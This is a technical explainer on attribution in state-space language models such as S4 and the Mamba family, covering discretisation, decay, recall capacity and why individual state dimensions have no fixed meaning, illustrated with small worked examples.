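# Attribution in state-space models: why their hidden states are hard to explain, and what probing and integrated gradients show

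## From a differential equation to a state updated at every token

A state-space model is a kind of neural network for sequences such as text, audio or DNA. It processes a sequence one element at a time and carries forward an array of numbers, called the state, whose size does not depend on the sequence's length. In a language model the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token changes the state, and the network uses the updated state to make its predictions.

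The equations come from control theory. In other fields, the term "state-space model" also covers hidden Markov models and Kalman filters, but here it means the family of neural networks that began with S4 in 2021. Gu and Dao (2023) brought this family into mainstream language modelling with *Mamba*. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, rely on attention layers, which compute a weight for every pair of tokens. Gu and Dao reported that Mamba was the first network without attention to match a strong transformer recipe, at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

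Researchers can inspect attention weights when asking which words led to a prediction. A state-space layer doesn't compute such weights, so attribution (dividing a model's output among its inputs or internal parts) has to start from the state and the rule that updates it.

### The continuous equation and its discrete form

The rule starts out as a linear differential equation with a readout:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B u(t)

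y(t) = C h(t)

The input u(t) is one number at each moment t, and so is the output y(t). The state h(t) is a vector of N numbers, and h′(t) is its rate of change. The matrix A sets how the state changes by itself, B sets how the input enters each of the N state dimensions, and C sets how much each dimension counts in the output. (Letters vary between papers. The S4 paper has x for the state, the Mamba papers have x for the input.)

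In most later models A is diagonal, so each state dimension obeys its own equation, h′ = a h + b u, where a is that dimension's diagonal entry. With no input, the solution is h(t) = e^(at) h(0). The stored value decays exponentially if a is negative and grows without bound if a is positive, so designers force a to be negative.

Text comes in separate tokens, so the model needs a rule that jumps from one token to the next. The textbook way to get one is the zero-order hold: assume that the input stays at the value u_t for an interval of length Δ, the step size. Multiply both sides of the equation by e^(−at), and the terms in h combine into the derivative of e^(−at) h. Integrating over the interval then gives

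h_t = e^(Δa) h_(t−1) + [(e^(Δa) − 1) / a] b u_t

The first factor is the decay of the old state. The bracket is the total input received during the interval, slightly reduced because the earlier input has already begun to decay. For a full matrix A, the two factors become exp(ΔA) and A⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I)B.

Gu and Dao give the zero-order hold as Mamba's rule, but the code they released runs a simpler one:

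h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t u_t

The subscripts on Δ_t and B_t are there because of Mamba's main innovation, described below. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, pointed out the mismatch and supplied the missing derivation. It keeps the decay exact and approximates the integral of the input by its value at the end of the interval times the interval's length. Expanding the bracket above as Δ + aΔ²/2 + … and keeping only the first term gives the same formula.

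The relative difference between the exact rule and the one in the released code depends on the product of Δ and a. Mamba begins training with base step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1 and with diagonal entries −1, −2, −3 and so on. For a = −1 and Δ = 0.001, the two rules agree to within 0.05 percent. For a = −16 and Δ = 0.1, the exact rule multiplies the input by 0.05, while the released code multiplies it by 0.1, twice as much. Anyone who computes attributions from the published formula instead of the one in the code will get contributions that do not add up to the layer's output.

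### From S4 to Mamba-2

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, made the approach practical with S4. Earlier work had found that a random matrix A performs badly. On a test in which the network receives a handwritten digit pixel by pixel, replacing the random matrix with one called HiPPO raised accuracy from 60 to 98 percent. HiPPO makes the state hold the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the input's history. Using it directly requires a lot of computation, so S4 rewrites it as a well-behaved matrix plus a small correction, which makes fast algorithms possible. S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, a task with sequences of 16,384 elements. It reached 88 percent accuracy, while all earlier models had done no better than random guessing, at 50 percent.

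In S4 the values of A, B, C and Δ are constants once training ends. Write Ā and B̄ for the decay and write factors after discretisation, and substitute the update rule into itself:

y_t = C B̄ u_t + C Ā B̄ u_(t−1) + C Ā² B̄ u_(t−2) + …

This is a convolution. The weight on an earlier input depends only on how many steps back it lies, so during training a computer can process the whole sequence in parallel. For the same reason, the influence of one position on another within a single S4 layer is the same for every text and needs to be computed only once.

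Gupta observed that S4 works nearly as well without the correction term, which leaves A diagonal. A state of N numbers then amounts to N separate one-number models that share an input, and the readout adds up their outputs. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, explained why the simplification works and built S4D, a diagonal version that performs comparably to S4 in almost all settings. They also found little practical difference between the zero-order hold and the bilinear formula of the original S4. S4 runs an independent recurrence for each feature, or channel, of a layer's input. The S5 layer, which Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) introduced in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, instead feeds all channels into one shared state, but Mamba went back to separate recurrences.

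Because its parameters are constant, an S4 layer processes a filler word the same way as a name that will matter a page later. Gu and Dao showed the effect of this with a task called selective copying, in which the network must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A plain S4 layer reached 18.3 percent accuracy. When they let the layer's parameters depend on the current token, accuracy rose to 97.0 percent, and the complete Mamba architecture reached 99.8 percent.

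At each token, the layer computes a write vector B_t, a readout vector C_t and a step size Δ_t from its current input. This dependence on the input is called selectivity. B_t and C_t are linear functions of the input, while Δ_t passes through the softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), which keeps it positive. The matrix A is a learned constant, but the decay exp(Δ_t A) changes with Δ_t. A large step size erases most of the old state and writes the current token strongly, while a step size near zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

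Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one state dimension, A = −1, B = 1 and the zero-order hold, the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t u_t

where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. This is the gate of older recurrent networks, a weighted average of past and present. Under the rule in the released code the new token's weight is Δ_t instead, and the two weights need not sum to one, so even this simplest state is no longer an average of its inputs.

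In Mamba-1, each channel has its own recurrence with N = 16 state dimensions and its own step size, while all channels in a layer share B_t and C_t. A layer with 2,048 channels therefore carries 32,768 numbers from token to token. Because the parameters now vary from token to token, the convolution shortcut no longer works, and Gu and Dao wrote a special routine for graphics processors to recover the lost speed. The routine keeps the full state in fast on-chip memory and writes only the layer's outputs to main memory, so a researcher who wants the state at every token has to compute it separately.

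Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, gave up some flexibility for speed. Their Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and gives each head a single decay number per token, so all the state dimensions in a head fade at the same rate. This makes the core computation two to eight times faster and a much larger state practical. In a recall test, where the network reads key-value pairs and must later return the value for a given key, accuracy improved each time they raised the state size N, from 16 to 64 and then to 256.

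In March 2026 Lahoti and colleagues made three further changes in Mamba-3. Each state update now includes part of the previous token's write along with the current one. The state can also rotate as well as shrink, which lets the model track whether it has seen an odd or an even number of ones. A state that only shrinks cannot do this. Optionally, each head can use several write vectors and several readout vectors per token instead of one of each, which adds computation without enlarging the state.

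| Model | Matrix A | Step size, write and readout vectors | Discrete rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 (2021) | HiPPO matrix, complex-valued | same for all tokens | bilinear |
| S4D (2022) | diagonal, complex-valued | same for all tokens | bilinear or zero-order hold |
| Mamba-1 (2023) | diagonal, real-valued | computed from the token | decay exp(Δ_t A), write Δ_t B_t u_t |
| Mamba-2 (2024) | one number per head | computed from the token | as in Mamba-1 |
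| Mamba-3 (2026) | one number per head, plus rotations, computed from the token | computed from the token | as in Mamba-1, plus a share of the previous write |

Most large language models that use such layers combine them with attention. Dao and Gu had already found that this helped in a 48-layer model with 350 million parameters. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.60 with Mamba-2 layers alone and 8.26 when six of the layers were attention. A comparable transformer had a perplexity of 8.68. They guessed that the attention layers look up individual earlier tokens, so the state doesn't have to hold everything.

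By October 2026, such hybrids were common in production. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, the Qwen models from 3.5 to 3.8, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Nemotron-3 uses Mamba-2, and its Super version has five state-space layers for every attention layer. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, a related design that modifies what the state already holds along the new token's key before writing the token. Liou and colleagues count it as a state-space model, but its update mixes the state dimensions, so formulas that assume a diagonal A do not apply to it unchanged.

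### The parts of a Mamba block

The recurrence is one component of a Mamba block, and a language model stacks dozens of these blocks. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes from block to block, and every block adds its output to it. A Mamba-1 block computes its output as follows.

1. Two linear projections turn the token's vector into two new ones, each twice as wide. One goes to the recurrence and the other to the gate.
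2. A short convolution replaces each channel's value on the main path with a weighted sum of its values at the current token and a few tokens before it.
3. The SiLU function, z multiplied by the sigmoid of z, lets large positive values through almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The result is the input u_t, and the layer also computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from it.
4. Each channel updates its recurrent state and reads out C_t · h_t. A skip term D u_t, with one learned number D per channel, joins the readout and takes the current input straight to the output. The sum is the token output y_t.
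5. The block multiplies y_t, channel by channel, by the SiLU of the gate vector.
6. An output projection mixes the channels, brings the vector back to its original width and adds it to the residual stream.

Unlike Mamba, Mamba-2 computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t directly from the block's input and has an extra normalisation before the output projection.

Several of these steps complicate attribution even before the state is considered. The convolution mixes some of the preceding tokens into u_t, so credit given to u_t does not belong to token t alone. The skip term and the residual stream let information bypass the recurrence. The gate can suppress a channel's output regardless of what its state contains.

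Papers use "hidden state" for three different arrays. The first is the recurrent state h_t, which is how Gu and Dao use the term, as do Lahoti and colleagues. The second is the token output y_t, for which *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how Mamba-2 learns simple random processes, uses the more precise name "state projection". The third is the vector in the residual stream. In a Mamba-1 layer with a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, the recurrent state has 32,768 numbers and the token output has 2,048.

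A finding about one of these arrays need not hold for the others. Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal values, can predict from the residual stream whether the current word is a verb. That information may have come from the word's embedding through the residual stream, without entering a recurrent state. Below, "recurrent state" always means h_t, the only one of the three arrays that the layer passes from one token to the next.

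### What attention makes explicit

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To produce its output at token i, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token j, scales the results, and applies the softmax function to get positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For a text of 100 tokens, the weights form a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. A language model uses only the half that covers each token and the ones before it, and a researcher can read off the weight of token 12 in the output at token 90.

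Such a table is a starting point, but it is far from a full attribution. It covers one head in one layer, and the values and all later layers also affect the answer. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) list several explanation methods for transformers that combine these tables across layers, and they recover a comparable table for Mamba by unrolling the recurrence.

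Attention stores the keys and values of the whole context, and Gu and Dao describe it as not compressing context. A recurrent layer, by contrast, has to fit everything into a state of fixed size. Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding the differences in Foundation Models* that softmax attention can be rewritten as a recurrence only if the state has infinite dimension, so a finite state can only approximate it.

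To speed up text generation, a small model often drafts several tokens ahead and the large model then rejects the bad ones. An attention layer can drop a rejected token by moving a pointer back in its stored list. Liou and colleagues observe that a recurrent state has no token history to point into, so serving software such as vLLM saves a copy of the state for every drafted token in case it needs to go back. It is hard to tell what a particular token left in the state for much the same reason, since the token isn't stored separately there.

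An attribution method takes a number, such as the score the model gives its predicted next word, and estimates how much each earlier token contributed to it. It can do the same for internal parts, such as channels or state dimensions. In a selective model, each token supplies a value for the layer to write and also sets Δ_t, B_t and C_t, which determine how much of the earlier tokens is kept and what the layer reads out. Methods such as integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, differ a good deal in how they handle a token's influence through Δ_t, B_t and C_t.

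### A three-token example

A model small enough to work by hand makes these questions concrete. It has one channel and two state dimensions, with no convolution, gate or skip term. Its parameters are

A = diag(−ln 2, −ln 10), B = C = (1, 1)

The logarithms give round numbers. Over a step of length 1, the first dimension keeps half of its value, since exp(−ln 2) = 1/2, and the second keeps a tenth. The three inputs are 4, 2 and 1, and the step sizes are 1, 1 and 2. A real Mamba layer would compute the step sizes from the tokens, and B and C would vary too. Here B and C are constant, and the step sizes can be treated as values the layer computed for this sequence. The state starts at (0, 0), and the update follows Mamba's released code, where the write is Δ_t B u_t.

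| Token | Input u_t | Step size Δ_t | Share of old state kept | Old state after decay | Write | New state h_t | Output y_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1/2, 1/10 | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/10 | (2, 0.4) | (2, 2) | (4, 2.4) | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/4, 1/100 | (1, 0.024) | (2, 2) | (3, 2.024) | 5.024 |

At the first token, the state has nothing to decay, and the layer adds the input, 4, to both dimensions. At the second token, the first dimension decays from 4 to 2 and the second dimension from 4 to 0.4, and the layer then adds 2 to each.

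The third token has the smallest input, 1, but a step size of 2. The longer step squares the decay factors, so the first dimension keeps only a quarter of its value and the second a hundredth. It also doubles the amount written to the state, so the input adds 2 to each dimension, as much as the input of 2 did one token earlier. The state ends at (3, 2.024), and the readout adds the two numbers to give 5.024.

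These steps are far longer than those Mamba starts training with, and at this length the choice of discretization rule makes a large difference. With the exact zero-order hold, the same inputs would give a final state of about (1.80, 0.44) and an output of about 2.24.

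## How the state blends and forgets tokens

HiPPO, the ancestor of these models, follows its differential equation more literally than its successors do, yet every number in its state has an exact definition. This suggests that the mismatch between a continuous equation and separate tokens is not what makes attribution difficult, even if no part of a state that moves smoothly through continuous time seems to belong to a particular word.

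### The meaning of a state dimension in HiPPO

*HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) uses a memory of N numbers to summarise a signal f as it arrives, up to the present moment t. The memory stores the polynomial of degree less than N that best fits the signal's history. The best fit depends on how much weight each part of the past gets. In the version known as LegS, every moment from 0 to t gets equal weight.

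The polynomial is a sum of standard building blocks, the Legendre polynomials g_0, g_1, g_2 and so on: a constant, a straight line, a parabola, then increasingly wavy curves. State dimension n holds the coefficient of g_n, which is the average of f(s) g_n(s) over the whole history. Differentiating that average with respect to t gives the rule for updating the state:

c′(t) = −(1/t) A c(t) + (1/t) B f(t)

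The choice of polynomials determines the constants A and B, without any training. With a single state dimension, both equal 1, and the state is the running mean of the input. A second dimension adds the input's overall upward or downward trend.

If a two-dimensional HiPPO state receives the inputs of the three-token example, 4, 2 and 1, as a curve with three equal steps, it ends up storing the mean, 2.33, and a trend coefficient of −1.15. These define a straight line whose average heights over the three steps are 3.67, 2.33 and 1.00. The line is a fair summary of the curve, but neither coefficient corresponds to a single token. Inputs of 5, 0 and 2 would produce the same two coefficients.

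The summary works best for smooth signals. Gu and colleagues prove that the more bounded derivatives a signal has, the faster the error shrinks as N grows, and they accurately reconstructed a million steps of noise without fast oscillations from just 256 numbers. Text is not smooth in this way, since neighbouring words can have unrelated values. Gu and colleagues also show that the state's sensitivity to any single earlier input is of order 1/t, however long ago the input arrived. Each word in a thousand-word text therefore has about a thousandth of the influence, and a low-degree polynomial blends it with its neighbours.

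In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that later models such as S4 and Mamba are initialized with the HiPPO matrix but drop the factor 1/t. Without that factor, the weight on the past fades exponentially instead of staying uniform. They add that implementations often leave out the change of basis that relates a diagonal matrix to the original one.

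Mamba's starting values −1, −2, −3 and so on are the diagonal of the HiPPO matrix with the sign reversed. Without the other entries, each state dimension is a fading sum of past inputs. At Mamba's initial base step sizes, the slowest of these sums takes 693 tokens to lose half of its content, and the fastest takes less than one token. Training can then change A, and selectivity gives each token its own step size and write vector, so the weighting of the past differs from text to text and no fixed set of polynomials fits it. A trained Mamba-1 layer retains at most a spread of fast and slow decay rates from HiPPO. In Mamba-2, all the state dimensions of a head fade at the same rate, so a single head lacks even that spread.

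### Text gives time no unit

For a sampled signal, the step size represents the time between readings, which is a hundredth of a second for a sensor that takes 100 readings per second. A suitable model can handle a sampling rate it was not trained on. Gu and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten characters from pen movements sampled at 100 hertz, then tested them at 200 hertz. A network with LegS memory still reached 88.8 percent accuracy, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, fell to 31.9 percent.

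Text has no sampling rate to fix the scale of the step size Δ_t. In any selective model, we can replace A by cA, every Δ_t by Δ_t/c and every write vector B_t by cB_t, where c is any positive number, without changing any state or output. The c cancels in both the decay exp(Δ_t A) and the write Δ_t B_t u_t. It also cancels under the exact zero-order hold, because the write factor there divides by the entries of A.

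In the three-token example with c = 10, the step sizes become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the entries of A and B grow tenfold, and the states are still (4, 4), (4, 2.4) and (3, 2.024). A step size of 0.1 is therefore not a tenth of anything in the text. Within a channel, it is informative to learn that one token has twice the step size of another. Comparing step sizes between layers means little unless one compares A and B as well. (In a real Mamba layer the softplus function computes Δ_t and cannot always produce the rescaled values exactly, so the rescaled version is a second description of the same computation and not necessarily a second set of weights.)

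Experiments can also test whether these models behave continuously. Yu, Lyu and Erichson (2026), in *Continuity Laws for Sequential Models*, call a model continuous if its outputs settle quickly on a single trajectory as one samples the same signal more finely. They trained S4 and S6, the selective recurrence at the core of Mamba, to recover the parameters of four simulated systems, such as a damped oscillator, from their movements. When they sampled the movements more finely and shrank the step size in proportion, S4 performed as well as before, but S6 got worse. S6 also got worse when they switched from the zero-order hold to the bilinear formula at the original sampling rate, while S4 barely changed.

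Their error bounds account for the difference. For a given S4 system, the input affects the error only through how fast the input changes. For S6, the error also grows with the size of the input and with how strongly the step size responds to it.

Yu and colleagues also scored datasets for continuity, or how much nearby elements resemble each other compared with distant ones. Text scored far lower than images read pixel by pixel. In a forecasting test, they gradually changed the same signals from 16 separate categories to continuous values. Of six architectures, Mamba-3 had the lowest error on the most discrete signals, and S4 had the lowest on the most continuous.

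Attribution is easier in S4 than in Mamba because the influence of one position on another in an S4 layer doesn't change from text to text. Continuity therefore isn't what makes attribution hard, since it would make S4 the harder case.

### Many histories, one state

The obstacle arises because a channel adds each new write to the N numbers it already holds. In the three-token example, the first state dimension ends at 3, with 0.5 from the first token, 0.5 from the second and 2 from the third. Any other split that adds up to 3 would give the same value.

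A second state dimension narrows the possibilities without settling the matter. Keep the step sizes and change the inputs from 4, 2 and 1 to 0, 4.067 and 0.992 (exactly, 0, 61/15 and 119/120):

| Token | State with inputs 4, 2, 1 | State with inputs 0, 4.067, 0.992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2.4) | (4.067, 4.067) |
| 3 | (3, 2.024) | (3, 2.024) |

The final states are identical, but the first token supplies 0.504 of the final output of 5.024 in the original sequence and nothing in the altered one. Nobody could tell which of these contributions is right from the final state alone, even by measuring it exactly.

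When a recurrence adds three inputs into two numbers, some change to the inputs leaves those numbers exactly as they were, whether or not the recurrence was derived from a differential equation. In a Mamba-1 channel with 16 state dimensions, if the step sizes and write vectors are held fixed, such a change always exists from the seventeenth token on, and may exist earlier.

Contributions cannot be read from the state alone, but someone who has recorded the inputs and step sizes can follow each write through the later decays and recover the 0.504. The network as a whole may also still distinguish the inputs when one layer's state is ambiguous. In the example, the token outputs are 8, 6.4 and 5.024 for the original inputs and 0, 8.133 and 5.024 for the altered ones, so a second layer would receive two different sequences.

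### How quickly a token's influence fades

Besides blending, the layer shrinks what it already holds. Wang and colleagues measure a token's influence by the derivative of the output at position t with respect to the input at an earlier position s. They prove that for a layer with diagonal decay factors between 0 and 1, this influence is at most a constant times

A_max^(t−s)

where A_max is the largest decay factor that occurs. The reason is that anything token s leaves in the state passes through one multiplication by a decay factor for every later token. The result holds with selectivity, because a token's effect on its own step size and write vector also reaches later outputs only through the state.

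How fast the bound shrinks depends on A_max, the largest decay factor. If A_max is 0.9, the bound falls to 0.003 percent of its initial value after a hundred tokens. If it is 0.999, the bound is still at 37 percent after a thousand tokens and takes ten thousand to reach 0.005 percent. A selective layer can bring its decay factors close to 1 by choosing step sizes near zero, so the theorem doesn't give a fixed distance at which a token's influence disappears. But in the Mamba models that Wang and colleagues measured, influence fell exponentially with distance from the start of training onward.

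Wang and colleagues also tested how this affects the models' behaviour. In one experiment, models classified small images from a sequence of 1,024 pixels and gave their answer at an extra token after the last pixel. The researchers then replaced either the first or the last 32 pixels with random noise. The table below includes H3 and RWKV, two other recurrent designs.

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Noise in the first 32 pixels | Noise in the last 32 pixels |
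|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Mamba's 12.6 percent is close to chance for ten classes. Fading influence explains why noise at the beginning does so little harm, but it may not fully explain the collapse when the noise is at the end. In Mamba, noise also changes the step sizes, and a large step size erases what earlier pixels left behind. H3 loses far less, so the size of the effect varies considerably among state-space models.

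Language models show the same tendency. Wang and colleagues hid a false statement in a long document and asked two models, each with about seven billion parameters, to retrieve it. Mistral, a transformer, did equally well wherever the statement appeared, while Mamba-Codestral did better when it appeared near the end. An attribution that gives most of the credit to the last few words of a prompt may therefore describe a Mamba model accurately, even where a human reader would credit the beginning.

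The most direct evidence that decay is responsible comes from changing the model. Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer Mamba to recall values from a list of 256 key-value pairs. When they fixed the decay factor of one state dimension at 1, so that this dimension never faded, accuracy rose from 36 to 56 percent. The dimension is still a sum over all the tokens, so the change removes forgetting in that dimension but not the blending.

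### What repeated layers do to tokens

Stacking layers lets information travel further, because it can move from a token to a nearby position in one layer and from there to a more distant one in the next. Wang and colleagues found that deeper Mamba models used long contexts better, but only up to a point. With a context of 2,048 tokens, models with more than 48 layers did worse than models with 16.

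They attribute the decline to over-smoothing, in which the vectors for different tokens become more and more alike. If each state is a weighted average of past inputs, two states can't differ by more than the inputs do. Their theorem shows that, for a sequence of T tokens, the largest difference between any two states is at most (1 − A_min^(T−1)) times the largest difference between the vectors that enter the state, where A_min is the smallest decay factor. This multiplier is always below 1 but approaches 1 as the sequence gets longer, so the theorem guarantees less smoothing in long contexts.

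The proof requires the decay factor and the step size to sum to at most 1 at every token. Wang and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy, but a state dimension with a = −1, the first of Mamba's starting values, violates it at every step size because e^(−Δ) + Δ is always greater than 1. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence here than the theorem. In every block of a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, the states differed less from token to token than their input vectors did. The block outputs also became more alike with depth, faster than in a transformer of the same size.

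Vo, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models*, use a differential equation to study the effect of depth. Its time variable t is the depth of the network, so a token's value x(t) changes as it passes through the layers, while position in the text remains discrete. To make the problem tractable, they assume one channel, the same weights in every layer, and a block with only the selective recurrence and a skip connection.

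For the first token, which has no predecessors, the equation is

x′(t) = μ Δ(x) x³

The cube appears because the layer multiplies the token's value by a write vector and a readout vector that are both proportional to that value. μ is the dot product of the weights that produce those two vectors. If μ is negative, x shrinks towards zero at the rate 1/√t, and Vo and colleagues prove that all later tokens do the same. If μ is positive, tokens grow without limit. If every token starts on the side where the step size shrinks as the token grows, they grow slowly, at a logarithmic rate under certain conditions on the starting values. If a token starts on the other side, it reaches infinity at a finite depth.

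A real network has a finite number of layers with different weights and normalises values between them, so these limits do not describe its behaviour. Vo and colleagues did find a modest effect in the predicted direction when they trained Mamba on Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 16.66 when the matrix that corresponds to μ had only positive eigenvalues and 17.28 when it had only negative ones.

The theorem's derivation begins by eliminating the recurrent state and writing each output as a weighted sum of the input tokens, a formula Vo and colleagues take from Ali, Zimerman and Wolf. The continuous treatment of depth therefore rests on explicit weights for each token's contribution, and nothing in the theorem makes the tokens inseparable.

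### Recall as hashing

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a state can hold before blending makes its contents interfere with each other. It does so for associative recall, the key-value lookup on which Mamba-2 improved as its state grew.

They use a simplified Mamba layer with no gate, step size or decay, so nothing in it depends on continuous time. The layer solves the task in four steps.

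1. The short convolution places each token next to its predecessor, so that when the layer reads a value it also has the key.
2. The layer computes a write vector k from the key and adds the product of the value's code v and k to the state. After all the pairs, the state is the sum of these products.
3. When a key returns as a query, the layer computes a readout vector q from it and multiplies the state by q. Each stored value then appears in the result with the weight k · q.
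4. If the codes of different keys are at right angles to each other, k · q is zero for every pair except the matching one, and the result is exactly the right value.

The codes can all be at right angles to each other only if there are at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary. With fewer dimensions, they can only be nearly perpendicular, and each wrong pair adds a small error to the answer. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, which stores items under shortened codes that can collide. Some of the errors are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel, and the total error grows only with the square root of the number of pairs.

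For a state of dimension N, token codes of dimension D, F pairs and a vocabulary of V words, they derive the approximate probability of a correct answer:

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. For D = 64, a vocabulary of 1,024 and 16 pairs, the formula gives 97 percent accuracy when N = 16. Halving the state to N = 8 lowers this to 81 percent, and so does keeping N = 16 and doubling the number of pairs to 32. A larger state can therefore hold more pairs at the same accuracy. The required product ND grows in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

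Koren and colleagues prove that any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs a number of bits that grows in the same way, so no other scheme could do fundamentally better. The size of a real layer's state also limits how many tokens it can record. The 32,768 numbers in the state of the Mamba-1 layer described earlier amount to about 524,000 bits at 16 bits each. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the state can record at most about 33,600 arbitrary tokens under any scheme.

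To test the formula, Koren and colleagues trained single-layer models with many combinations of N and D. They kept the best of several runs for each combination because they wanted to measure what a layer can store, not how reliably training finds the solution. The stripped-down layer's accuracies were close to the predicted curve. A full Mamba layer, with its gate and decay restored, followed a curve of the same shape after they halved one constant to fit. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 words, accuracy fell somewhat faster than the formula predicts. Removing the convolution from a minimal version of the layer made recall fail completely, as the four steps would suggest.

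They also gave pretrained Mamba-2 language models lists of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values. At every model size from 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the lists got longer. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones did not rank in order of size, so the formula is not yet as precise for language models as it is for artificial tasks.

Koren and colleagues also looked inside the state of their trained stripped-down models. The raw numbers looked random, so they multiplied the state by the model's embedding and projection weights, which translate its codes back into vocabulary words. The result was a table with a row for each possible value and a column for each possible key, with large entries for the pairs that had been in the list.

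## Why a state dimension has no fixed meaning

The numbers in Koren and colleagues' trained state look random, which is unsurprising because a recurrence without decay has no preferred axes for the state. The same information can be in one state dimension or spread over all of them without changing the outputs.

### Equal outputs from different states

A quantity is identifiable if a system's input-output behaviour determines it. The contribution of a single state dimension is not identifiable.

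1. The rest of the network receives the state only through the readout, C h.
2. For any invertible matrix T, the system (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) gives the same outputs as (A, B, C) for every input, but its state is Th instead of h.
3. A dimension's share of the output, which is its value times its readout weight, generally differs between the two systems.

The second premise has a short proof. If the new state was T h_(t−1) at the previous token, the new decay turns it into TĀT⁻¹T h_(t−1) = TĀ h_(t−1), and adding the new write TB̄u_t gives T h_t. The new readout is then CT⁻¹T h_t = C h_t. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) includes this result as a lemma, and *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) states it for parameters that change from step to step, as they do in a selective layer. More data does not remove the ambiguity, a point that *Learning-to-Defer in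 Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) makes about a related family of statistical models, whose shared coordinates are generally not unique even with unlimited data.

These works establish the equivalence. The claims that follow about shares, probes and Mamba layers are derived from it and from the layers' equations, not from experiments.

In the three-token example, suppose T is [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. The first new dimension is the sum of the two old ones, and the second is their difference. The write vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0), and the readout vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 0). The decay is no longer diagonal. Over a step of length 1, each new dimension keeps 0.3 of its own value and receives 0.2 of the other's. Over a step of length 2, these fractions are 0.13 and 0.12.

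| Token | Original state | New state | Output of both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | (8, 0) | 8 |
| 2 | (4, 2.4) | (6.4, 1.6) | 6.4 |
| 3 | (3, 2.024) | (5.024, 0.976) | 5.024 |

In the original system, the two dimensions contribute 3 and 2.024 to the final output. In the new one, they contribute 5.024 and 0.

Other matrices divide the total differently. With T = [[1, s], [0, 1]], the shares are 3 + 2.024s and 2.024(1 − s), so they can be any two numbers that add up to 5.024, depending on s. For s = 2 they are 7.048 and −2.024, and the second dimension seems to reduce the output.

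A dimension with a share of zero can still affect the output. In the new system, the second dimension holds 1.6 after the second token, and the decay step then adds 0.12 times that value, or 0.192, to the first dimension. Setting the second dimension to zero at that moment would lower the final output from 5.024 to 4.832.

### Do real layers fix the axes?

One objection is that researchers don't study a trained Mamba layer under an arbitrary change of basis T. The layer comes with specific weights and a diagonal A, and these define its state dimensions.

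For Mamba-1 this objection is largely right. When A and the transformed matrix A′ are both diagonal, the relation TA = A′T gives T_ij a_j = a′_i T_ij for every entry of T, so T_ij can be nonzero only where a_j = a′_i. If all the decay rates are different, each row of T has a single nonzero entry, so T can reorder and rescale the dimensions but cannot mix them. Rescaling multiplies a dimension's value and divides its readout weight by the same number, so its share of the output stays the same.

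The channels of a Mamba-1 layer share B_t and C_t, so the same change of basis T has to work for all of them. T can always reorder or rescale the state dimensions, because the linear weights that produce B_t and C_t can absorb those changes. It can mix two dimensions only if, within each channel, both decay at the same rate.

Dao and Gu note that almost every state-space model with a dense real matrix A is equivalent to one with a complex diagonal matrix, and *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) describes diagonal forms as modelling choices rather than truths unless further structure supports them. The diagonal axes are still special because they are the eigenvectors of A, the patterns that decay without mixing into others, and they can be computed in any basis. Someone who had only the mixed version of the three-token example could compute the eigenvectors of its decay matrix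 and recover the shares 3 and 2.024. When the decay rates differ, each share belongs to a particular decay rate, whatever coordinates describe the state.

This still identifies a dimension only as the part of a channel's memory that fades at a certain rate, and what the layer writes there changes from token to token with B_t and Δ_t. Even HiPPO's exactly defined coefficients are one choice among several, just as a fitted straight line can be described by its mean and trend or by its heights at both ends.

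Mamba-2 uses a single decay number per head, a_t, so the decay matrix is a_t I, and T(a_t I)T⁻¹ = a_t I for every invertible T. Every direction is an eigenvector, so the decay matrix can't be used to identify a preferred basis. With a state dimension of 64, T has 4,096 entries, and the recurrence requires only that T be invertible. As in Mamba-1, heads that share write and readout vectors must share the same T.

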